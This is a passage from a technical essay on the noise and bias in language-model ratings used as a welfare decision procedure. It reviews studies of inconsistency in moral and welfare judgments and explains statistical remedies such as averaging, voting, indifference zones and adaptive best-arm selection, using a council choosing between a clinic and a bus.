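Himmelreich found by accident that GPT-4o's answers can shift between sessions. On 5 March 2026, the model said yes to the original trolley question in 30% of 1,000 runs. Nine days later, the same version said yes in 14% of 100 runs, a difference too large to put down to chance. The rates were steady within each session. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters but hadn't saved the data that might have confirmed it. An analyst who estimates noise from reruns on a single afternoon will miss this kind of variation.

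In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for contradictions between models' answers. They wrote four scenarios, such as how to divide a library budget, and framed each in three ways for each of three moral theories. Three small open models answered every version once. They then translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. Under the utilitarian framings, 7 of the 36 pairs (19%) conflicted. The paper gives the average as 22%, which its table doesn't support. The highest rate was 78%, for duty-based framings of a scenario about lying to a dying mother.

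This study is weak evidence about noise. In one utilitarian framing of the library case, rural branches would gain more from the money than city ones, and in another, spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use. A good utilitarian should answer these differently because the stated facts differ. The test for inconsistency was also so strict that it counted answers that hardly contradict each other. One pair failed because the first answer made the morality of the lie depend on motives and consequences, while the second required weighing honesty against harm. Each model also answered each version only once, so the study can't separate the effect of the framing from ordinary variation between runs.

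However, even trivial edits to a prompt can change a model's choices. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had shown. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models also ranked countries differently in different deployment contexts.

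### Subtracting two moral ratings

The experiment most like a welfare procedure is in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), where models rated both options in a dilemma and Huang subtracted one rating from the other. Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, some released in 2026, with various amounts of reasoning. Each of the 20 dilemmas had one option that produces the greater good by causing harm or breaking a moral rule, and another that follows the rule.

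A model rated the acceptability of each course in a separate request, so it couldn't adjust one rating to fit the other. Huang used 24 versions of the request, which varied the wording, the direction of the scale, its length (0 to 10 or 0 to 100) and whether the question was about acceptability or its opposite. Huang converted every rating to a number between 0 and 1, then subtracted the rating of the rule-keeping course from that of the other course. The difference lies between −1 and 1, and its sign shows which course the model favours.

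Across equivalent versions, these differences had a standard deviation between 0.10 and 0.21, depending on the model and its settings, with a median of 0.14. Huang had already removed the part due to chance variation within a version. For a procedure that picks one version at random, the remaining standard deviation is the part of σ_D that comes from phrasing. At the median, keeping reversals to 5% requires a gap of at least 0.23 between the two courses, or 23 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The required gap is 16 points for the least variable model and settings, and 35 for the most variable. Run-to-run noise would increase these gaps. The calculation treats the model's own average over all versions as the correct answer, so it leaves out any error common to all of them.

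Many dilemmas easily exceeded that threshold because the models' differences spread over the whole range from −1 to 1. For the same reason, a single version preserved the order of the dilemmas well, with a coefficient between 0.79 and 0.97. But the wide spread and high coefficient don't make the choice more reliable in a dilemma where the two courses are 5 points apart.

Yes/no questions did much worse than ratings. Huang asked the model whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed that course. With reasoning off and "yes" listed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly answered "no" to both questions, so it endorsed the greater-good course 91 percentage points less often when endorsement required a "yes" than when it required a "no".

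Flipping the question can also miss a bias. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning passed that test, with an 8-point gap that could have been chance. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it favoured the affirmative verdict, whichever action that supported, by 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias. One configuration, Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning, had only small biases of every kind.

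Huang's results are compatible with Yagubyan's finding that direct choices were steadier than separate scores, because the two measured different errors. A forced choice can be very steady from run to run and still depend heavily on how the question is asked. Separate ratings vary more between runs, but Huang's depended less on the form of the question. Averaging repeated ratings reduces run-to-run noise but not format bias, so separate ratings are often the better starting point when it is practical to repeat them.

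Training can make a model more consistent without making it a better judge. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model that had learned from grading its own moral arguments flipped 6.6% of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas when the two options swapped places, down from 14.3% before training. But it accepted a user's slanted framing of a situation more often, in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. It sided with whoever was telling the story in 44% of cases, about as often as before. A procedure that picked its rater by flip rate would still choose the trained version.

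Discussion between models also changes their ratings. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), six models rated how acceptable harmful actions were on a scale from 1 to 7, both alone and after discussion in groups of two or three copies. Each trial was repeated three times. In dilemmas that involve directly harming someone to benefit others, discussion raised the odds of a rating above any given level by about 80%. Repeating the discussion wouldn't average out this shift, because it is a bias of the group procedure.

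### From rating answers to rating welfare

Some of these findings should carry over to welfare ratings. Reruns can differ even at temperature 0, the changes concentrate on a minority of cases, and models differ so much that each needs its own measurement. The percentages don't carry over, because a flip rate depends on the margins between options in the test set, and the gap between two answers to a coding question doesn't indicate the gap in welfare between a clinic and a bus. Ratings of moral acceptability also aren't estimates of welfare, since a model may rate pushing someone off a bridge as unacceptable while predicting that it would leave more people alive.

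There is little direct evidence on noise in welfare ratings. One early test used quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) tested three models on 200 pairs of patients, asking which patient to see first based only on the QALYs gained. It measured their agreement with a set of expert decisions using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.09 on every repeat (standard deviation 0.00), which means it agreed on about 55% of pairs if each patient in a pair was equally likely to be the right choice.

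Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored even lower than GPT-4o, at 0.013 and 0.022, and their scores varied much more, with standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.15. GPT-4o was by far the most repeatable, but none of the three was much use for this task. The paper suggests that asking the models to reason through each QALY estimate might have helped, for instance by getting them to take into account that one day's difference hardly changes a QALY total. All three models are now long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do.

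*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) had models choose which preventive services, such as screening tests, a doctor should prioritise in a short appointment, and scored the choices by the life-years they would gain. The models' priorities correlated with physicians' at 0.83 on average. When time was short, both moved towards the services with the highest yield, and both became less consistent. That fits the idea that noise matters most when a rater has to separate good options from one another. The correlation doesn't measure accuracy, though, because physicians' own choices left room for improvement.

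Life satisfaction is even closer to what a utilitarian wants to know. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) had six recent models predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 survey respondents in 66 countries and territories, on a scale from 1 to 10. Among people at the same income level, actual satisfaction had a standard deviation of 2.17 points on average, while the predictions had standard deviations between 0.86 and 1.64.

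This narrowing isn't necessarily a fault in a rater, because correct expected values would also vary less than individual answers. Errors in how much weight a rater gives each circumstance are more worrying. Each step up the ten-step income scale was associated with an extra 0.22 points of satisfaction in the survey and 0.24 to 0.28 in the models' predictions. If the survey figure were the true effect of income, the six models would rate a cash programme worth 1 point per person at between 1.10 and 1.31. With any of them as the rater, the procedure would choose that programme over a correctly rated clinic worth 1.05.

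Pataranutaporn and colleagues found errors of this kind in the four older models they tested. All four gave too little weight to how much freedom people feel they have over their lives, and three gave too much to education. A council using any of those three would tend to overrate a new college and underrate a measure that gives tenants more control over their homes, and switching to another of the three wouldn't reveal the mistake.

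Powdthavee also gave Claude Sonnet 5 the profiles of 2,000 respondents, each in ten versions that differed only in income. On average, the model predicted markedly higher satisfaction as income rose. The difference between two predictions for the same respondent estimates the welfare effect of changing that person's income, which comes close to rating the effect of an action. Running all 20,000 profiles several times would show how much these estimates vary between runs, and so give a σ_D for a real welfare question.

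## What should the procedure do when the margin is small?

If the margin is small relative to the noise, the simplest remedy is to rate each action several times and compare the averages. When the ratings have independent errors with standard deviation σ, an average of k of them has a standard deviation of σ/√k. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/k). Using this as σ_D in the reversal formula gives the number of ratings each action needs:

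k ≥ 2(zσ/Δ)²

Here z is 1.28 for a 10% chance of a reversal, 1.64 for 5% and 2.33 for 1%. With σ = 1, the rule gives:

| Margin | Ratings per action for 10% | For 5% | For 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 22 | 44 |
| 0.25 | 53 | 87 | 174 |
| 0.1 | 329 | 542 | 1,083 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of ratings needed, while cutting the reversal rate from 5% to 1% only doubles it. If each run rates both actions, an analyst can measure σ_D from the differences between the paired ratings and needs (zσ_D/Δ)² runs. With its margin of 2 and σ_D of 5, the council needs 17 runs to reduce reversals to 5%.

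The rule assumes that the averages are approximately normally distributed. This is usually reasonable with 20 or more ratings, but not if the rater occasionally makes huge mistakes. Cantelli's inequality, which allows for such mistakes, requires 152 ratings where the table has 22.

### Errors that averaging doesn't remove

Averaging only reduces errors that change from one repeat to the next. If a bias of 3 points favours the bus, the council's averages will converge on a 1-point lead for the bus, however many runs it does.

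If every repeat uses the same prompt, its wording causes a fixed error of this kind. In Huang's test of moral ratings, the difference between two actions' ratings varied across equivalent wordings with a standard deviation of about 14 points on a 100-point scale. If the true difference is 10 points, a procedure that picks one wording at random and reruns it endlessly still chooses the wrong action 24% of the time. Averaging over six randomly picked wordings, each rerun endlessly, reduces this to 4%.

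Repeated ratings should also come from separate requests. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) studies language models that rate many items in one context, and finds that a rating can depend on the one just before it. Its statistical model also includes an effect that shifts all the ratings in a batch. That effect largely cancels when two actions in the same batch are compared, but it doesn't average out over repeats within the batch. If ten repeats in one conversation had errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they would be only as informative as 1.8 independent ratings.

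Adding other models has limited value because their errors are correlated. Hossain and colleagues found that changing the model family, prompt style or random training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a cheaper kind of judge was confidently wrong, and the median of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 73 of them. (The answer key may be wrong in some of these cases, which would also make the judges agree against it.) Combining the votes more cleverly does not fix this either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that no weighting of its nine judges could extract a third independent vote.

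A council with a fixed budget should therefore consider what it could buy instead of more ratings. *Bounded Morality* defines moral regret as the expected loss from reasoning with limited rather than unlimited resources. If every rating leaves out effects more than five years away, adding a twentieth rating does not reduce the regret from that omission. Ten ratings that include later effects may be a better use of the same money.

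### Averaging or voting?

Instead of averaging, a procedure can use voting, which chooses the action that gets the higher rating in more runs. With normal noise this wastes information, because a run in which the clinic leads by 12 points counts the same as one in which it leads by 1. With σ = 1 and a margin of 0.5, voting takes 35 runs to reduce reversals to 5%, compared with 22 for averaging.

Voting needs far fewer runs than averaging when the rater makes rare, large mistakes that are equally likely in either direction. Suppose the margin is 1 and the estimated difference usually has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, but one run in 50 contains an error of 50 points. Averaging then needs about 150 runs to reduce reversals to 5%, while voting needs 5.

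Lopsided noise has the opposite effect. In the earlier example where the bus won 90% of runs although the clinic was better, adding votes makes the procedure more likely to choose the bus, whereas averaging 55 runs picks the clinic 98% of the time. Before choosing between the two methods, an analyst should look at the distribution of the differences. If the mean and the median of many runs favour different actions, averaging and voting will choose different actions too.

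*DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, takes the median of three judges' scores so that one unusually strict or lenient judge can't move the result. It also argues against the mean because, when two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, the mean is a score no judge chose. Guarding against an outlying judge is a reason to use the median for welfare ratings too, but the second argument doesn't apply to them, because an estimate of expected welfare can properly fall between the individual ratings.

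With some models, an analyst can read off the probability of every possible score and compute the mean from a single request. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared this mean with the single most likely score, which a model gives at temperature 0. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored answers separately without reasoning first, using the mean raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 84% to 88%. Much of the gain came from the 17% of pairs whose most likely scores were tied. In 72% of those pairs, the better answer had the higher mean.

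This result is a reason not to rely on temperature 0 to remove noise. Temperature 0 makes the answer more repeatable by always choosing the most probable score, which discards slight preferences that an average would keep. Wang and colleagues also found that the scores were less spread out when the model reasoned first. But that spread is measured after one line of reasoning, and the model might reason differently on another run, so the spread can't be used as an estimate of σ_D.

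For votes, Yagubyan measured how quickly a majority settles down. The figures show how often a majority of a few runs matched the majority of all 50:

| Questions | Runs for 90% agreement | Runs for 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 11 |
| Fewer than 10% minority verdicts | 1 | 3 |
| At least 10% minority verdicts | 15 | more than 50 |

According to the paper's summary, 15 runs are enough for 95% agreement on the high-variance questions, but its results show only 90% agreement at 15 runs. That figure is an average, and the number of runs needed varies widely within the group. A question on which 24% of runs go against the majority needs 9 runs for 95% agreement, while one with a 45% minority needs about 270. Agreement is also measured against the judge's own usual verdict, so a judge that always favours its own style would score perfectly.

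### Deciding in advance which margins matter

Collecting 270 votes on a near-tie is usually a waste, because choosing the worse action would lose little welfare. In 1954, the statistician Robert Bechhofer proposed fixing the smallest difference worth detecting, Δ₀, before collecting any data. Margins below Δ₀ form the *indifference zone*, in which either choice is acceptable.

Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, explain why a plan with a fixed number of ratings needs something like this. Suppose the council wants to choose the better action at least 95% of the time, however small the margin. As the margin shrinks to zero, the chance of choosing the clinic approaches its value at an exact tie, whichever action is better. The council's target requires that chance to be at least 95% when the clinic is barely better and at most 5% when the bus is barely better, so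 the value at the tie would have to be both, which is impossible.

Under Bechhofer's method, the procedure rates every action equally often and picks the one with the highest average. With two actions, the rule above gives the number of ratings, with Δ₀ in place of Δ. The number needed per action rises slowly as actions are added. For σ = 1, Δ₀ = 0.5 and a 5% chance of error, each action needs 22 ratings if there are 2 actions, 30 if there are 3, 38 if there are 5 and 47 if there are 10. These numbers are for the hardest case, in which every other action is exactly Δ₀ worse than the best.

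A method can offer two guarantees. One is to find the best action whenever it leads by at least Δ₀. The other is to find an action within Δ₀ of the best, whatever the true values are. A utilitarian needs the second because it limits the welfare lost when several actions are close together. Hong and colleagues report that Bechhofer's method provides both guarantees, but that some later methods provide only the first. Fabian (1962) showed in *On Multiple Decision Methods for Ranking Population Means* that Bechhofer's original guarantee could be strengthened without lowering the chance of a correct decision.

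Choosing Δ₀ requires a judgment about welfare that can't be derived from statistics. Δ₀ should be a total for everyone affected, because a difference of 0.01 points per resident sounds negligible but adds up to 1,000 points in a city of 100,000. The council should set Δ₀ before it sees any ratings, so that it can't widen the zone to call an unwelcome result a tie.

### Spending ratings on the close rivals

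Bechhofer's method collects as many ratings for a clearly worse proposal as for a close rival. Research on *best-arm identification* develops procedures that determine after each rating whether to stop and, if not, which proposal to rate next. The name comes from the problem of finding which of several slot machine arms has the highest average payout.

Ruling out a rival that trails by Δⱼ takes a number of ratings proportional to 1/Δⱼ², just as in the sample-size rule. The total cost therefore grows with

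H = Σⱼ 1/Δⱼ²

The clinic leads the council's other four proposals by 2, 4, 6 and 8 points. H, the sum of the inverse squares of these margins, is 0.25 + 0.063 + 0.028 + 0.016, or 0.356. The bus, which trails by 2 points, accounts for 70% of it. The sixth proposal, worth −50, would add 0.0001.

In *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification*, Yao, Zhao and Zhou (2026) proved how the minimum number of ratings depends on the gaps when the noise is normal, and checked the main theorems by computer. Apart from a constant factor, this minimum is H times the sum of two terms. The first is log(1/α), where α is the accepted chance of error. The second accounts for the extra ratings needed because the procedure doesn't know how far behind the rivals are. It is zero if all the gaps are of similar size, and grows if the ratings needed are spread over gaps of many different sizes.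 For σ = 1 and two rivals that trail by 0.5 and 1, H is 5. Any procedure that is right 95% of the time for every possible set of gaps must then use at least 27 ratings on average over the possible orderings of the actions.

The sum is still only a guide to the exact number of ratings needed. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) shows that with three or more actions, the minimum number for very low error rates can't generally be written as a sum over rivals. According to *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (2026), if the number of ratings is fixed in advance and split by a set plan, the rival that is hardest to distinguish from the best action determines how fast the error rate falls as that number grows.

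The most efficient way to divide ratings between two actions is in proportion to the standard deviation of each action's ratings. If the standard deviations are 1 and 3, a split that gives the noisier action three quarters of the ratings needs 20% fewer ratings than an equal split to reach the same σ_D.

But with more actions, allocating ratings by noise alone can waste them. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) presents a method that gives more of a judge's ratings to the items whose scores vary most. It matched the accuracy of the closest practical alternatives with almost half the ratings. The method is designed to keep the largest error in any score small, which suits someone who needs every score. If the clinic and the bus have noise of 3 points and the −50 proposal has noise of 9, the method would give 82% of the ratings to the −50 proposal, which nobody will choose.

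### An adaptive run with three actions

Suppose the council compares the clinic (52), the bus (50) and a playground (46). Each rating has noise of 3 points, Δ₀ is 2 and the accepted chance of error is 5%. Hong and colleagues describe an early elimination procedure by Edward Paulson that suits this case. In each round, the council rates every remaining action once and adds up how far each is ahead of the others. After n rounds, it drops any action that trails another by at least a − λn in total, where

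a = ln((m − 1)/α) · σ²/(Δ₀ − λ)

m is the number of actions at the start and λ is any number between 0 and Δ₀. With λ = 1, a is ln(40) × 9, or 33.2, and the lead needed falls by 1 point each round. Here is a made-up run:

| Round | Clinic | Bus | Playground | Clinic's total lead over bus | Clinic's total lead over playground | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 48 | 47 | 7 | 8 | 32.2 |
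| 2 | 50 | 55 | 44 | 2 | 14 | 31.2 |
| 3 | 54 | 46 | 49 | 10 | 19 | 30.2 |
| 4 | 49 | 53 | 43 | 6 | 25 | 29.2 |
| 5 | 56 | 49 | 45 | 13 | 36 | 28.2 |
| 6 | 51 | 54 | – | 10 | – | 27.2 |
| 7 | 54 | 47 | – | 17 | – | 26.2 |
| 8 | 52 | 52 | – | 17 | – | 25.2 |
| 9 | 47 | 51 | – | 13 | – | 24.2 |
| 10 | 53 | 46 | – | 20 | – | 23.2 |
| 11 | 52 | 48 | – | 24 | – | 22.2 |

The council drops the playground after round 5 and the bus after round 11. It uses 27 ratings in total, compared with 51 under Bechhofer's method (17 for each action). A less lucky run would take longer, but no run can go past round 34, because by then the lead needed to drop an action has fallen below zero.

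The threshold is high in the early rounds because an early lead can be due to noise. The clinic was 7 points ahead of the bus after one round, but in round 2 the bus was ahead by 5. Because noise makes the lead fluctuate, someone who checks it after every rating and stops when it looks large will often stop when noise has exaggerated it. If two actions are exactly equal, a lead of 1.96 standard errors appears in 5% of single checks, but it appears at some point in 19% of runs with 10 checks and in 37% of runs with 100.

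Checking after every run and stopping early adds the most error when the margin is small. If the margin is a tenth of σ_D, a fixed plan needs 271 runs for a 5% chance of error. A council that stops as soon as either action leads by 1.64 standard errors has a 4% chance of choosing the wrong action after the first run, and later checks add to that chance.

Valid stopping rules require a larger lead. Hong and colleagues describe one that needs no indifference zone. For two actions and a 5% chance of error, it requires a lead of about 2.8 standard errors after 10 runs and 3.1 after 100. If the actions are tied, it may never stop, so the council would still want a limit on the number of runs.

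Adaptive methods also depend more on a correct model of the noise. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) simulated a search for the answers that a judge would usually give the top score. With a suitable model, adaptive sampling matched the final accuracy of even sampling with 81% to 88% less sampling. With an unsuitable model, it reached confident but wrong estimates sooner, and its 90% intervals contained the true count only 13% to 23% of the time. Adaptive sampling concentrates on uncertain cases, and in that simulation the unsuitable model handled those cases badly.

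### Reporting a tie

A procedure that still can't separate two actions could report a tie, as JEREMY does. The report is useful only if it distinguishes actions that are practically equivalent from actions that might not be. If the clinic leads by 0.3 points, give or take 0.5, and Δ₀ is 1, the two actions are practically equivalent. If it leads by 0.3, give or take 5, they might not be, and a lot of welfare may depend on the choice.

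Ratings can also be equal because the scores are too coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so two answers to the same question tied about 67% of the time. In a further test with 7,000 pairs, 3,662 had equal scores although one answer was better according to the reference labels. When asked to compare these pairs directly, GPT-5 picked the better answer 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 66% where the true gap was small and 94% where it was large, so some of the ties had hidden large differences.

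Averaging can recover differences smaller than one step of the rating scale only if repeated ratings vary by about as much as that step. A rater that rounds to the nearest 5 and has almost no noise will rate both 50 and 52 as 50 every time. So the council should try a direct comparison before reporting a tie.

### Is it worth waiting?

After the procedure reports a tie, the council still has to choose what to do. If it builds nothing while it thinks, residents go without both the clinic and the bus. Waiting is itself an action with its own welfare total, and noise in the ratings justifies it only if better information would raise welfare by more than the delay lowers it.

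In the council's case, the clinic leads by 3 points in a single run, σ_D is 5 and the reliability of the differences is 0.5. Perfect information would be worth 0.79 points. By the same kind of calculation, one further run would be worth 0.28 points, four would be worth 0.55 and nine would be worth 0.66. If getting four more runs delayed the project and the delay reduced welfare by 1 point, the council should choose the clinic now. Rerunning a language model usually takes minutes, so it will often be worthwhile even when little is at stake. The objection matters more for slower ways of getting information, such as a survey or a committee.

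### Deferring to a person

People can have information that the program lacks, and their errors may differ from a model's, but their judgments are noisy too. Yagubyan cites earlier studies in which human evaluators agreed on 81% of comparisons in one setting and 66% in another. If an official's comparison is as noisy as one run of the program, consulting the official is worth the same 0.28 points as another run. Consulting an official with a σ_D of 1 would be worth 0.74 points. If the official's time is worth 0.5 points, only the second official is worth consulting.

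The council should also combine the two opinions instead of discarding the program's. If the margin is 2 and each source has a σ_D of 5, relying on either one alone leads to the wrong choice 34% of the time. Averaging them lowers this to 29% if their errors are independent.

For the sake of accountability, some people would want a person to decide even where the person is less accurate than the procedure. An act utilitarian can count accountability, like fairness, only for its effects on welfare, such as those of greater public trust.

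### Keeping the status quo

Preferring the existing arrangement in close cases avoids the welfare lost in switching, and it makes sense if most proposed changes are harmful. Both reasons concern welfare, so the ratings should include the losses from switching, and the prior should reflect how often changes are harmful. If they do, an extra preference for the existing arrangement counts both reasons twice and biases the choice.

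Suppose σ_D is 5 and the council makes a change only if its rating leads by at least 5 points. When the change is truly better by 2 points, the council rejects it 73% of the time and loses 1.45 points on average. When the change is truly worse by 2 points, the council adopts it 8% of the time and loses 0.16 points on average. If both cases are equally common, the average loss is 0.81 points, compared with 0.69 for always choosing the higher-rated option.

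### Choosing at random

The best argument for a lottery is fairness. When two families have nearly equal claims to a housing grant, a coin toss gives each the same chance, while a fixed tie-breaking rule might always favour the same kind of applicant. A coin toss also loses little welfare in a close case. Compared with choosing the better option, it loses half the margin on average, which is at most Δ₀/2 inside the indifference zone.

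The expected welfare of a lottery is an average of its options' welfare, so it can't exceed that of the best option. If the ratings are unbiased, following them loses less welfare on average than tossing a coin. A coin does better if the ratings are biased towards the worse action by more than the margin. However, someone who doesn't know which action the bias favours should still expect the ratings to be right more often than a coin. A utilitarian therefore has a reason to randomise only if the lottery itself produces welfare, for example because the losing family resents the result less.

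Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) rule out lotteries in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*. They consider only plans that fix what to do in each state and at each time, partly for simplicity and partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

### Planners that represent uncertainty

Kolker and colleagues' planner explicitly accounts for uncertainty about what will happen and about which moral theory is right. For each outcome a plan could lead to, it checks whether someone looking back from that outcome could object to the plan. Under act utilitarianism, they could object if another plan both could have turned out better and had higher expected utility beforehand. For each plan, the planner adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that face objections, counting an outcome's probability once per objection, and it chooses the plan with the lowest total.

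In one example, Hal has lost his insulin and can either wait two hours for a delivery or steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. Each death counts as −10. Hal has a 60% risk of dying in each hour he waits, so waiting has an expected utility of −8.4, while stealing at once has an expected utility of −5.

If act utilitarianism is the only theory, the planner always chooses the plan with the highest expected utility. That plan faces no objections because no other plan has higher expected utility. Every plan with lower expected utility faces at least one, since its worst outcome must be worse than the best plan's best outcome. The calculation therefore already includes uncertainty about outcomes, but errors in the estimates affect this planner exactly as they affect a simple comparison of totals. Waiting would be better if its true risk were below 29% an hour, and the planner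 cannot represent how sure anyone is of the 60% estimate.

An indifference zone would be easy to add. The planner could allow an objection only if the other plan's expected utility was higher by more than Δ₀. Plans within Δ₀ of the best would then face no objections, and the planner could pass them to a person or choose among them by cost, as it already does when plans tie.

### How to report a choice

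Someone who has to act on the procedure's choice needs to know how easily it could be wrong and how much that would matter. Suppose the council planned on 17 runs and found the clinic ahead by 2.4 points on average. Its past cases suggest that true differences between its proposals have a standard deviation of 5 points. It could report:

1. *The estimated margin.* After shrinkage, the clinic leads by 2.3 points.
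2. *The difference noise.* σ_D is 5 points for one run and 1.2 for the average of 17. All the runs used the same model and wording on the same day.
3. *The chance of a reversal.* Given the observed lead, there is a 2.7% chance that noise has put the wrong action ahead.
4. *The expected welfare loss.* It is about 0.01 points, so further runs would be worth almost nothing.
5. *Sources of error left unmeasured.* These include the model's biases, the choice of wording, effects on people whom the ratings left out, and anything that happens after the period they cover.

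The last item needs a number too, or readers may take the 2.7% for the whole risk. The council can add that an error of 2.3 points in the clinic's favour from these sources would account for its entire estimated lead. A reader who knows that rewording the request often moves the difference by 5 points will then know to try other wordings next.

The report should also state the stopping rule, because a run that ends when the lead is large tends to overstate the margin. In the adaptive run above, the clinic finished 2.2 points ahead per round when its true margin was 2. If the size of the margin matters for another decision, such as how much to pay for the clinic, the council should estimate it from new ratings.
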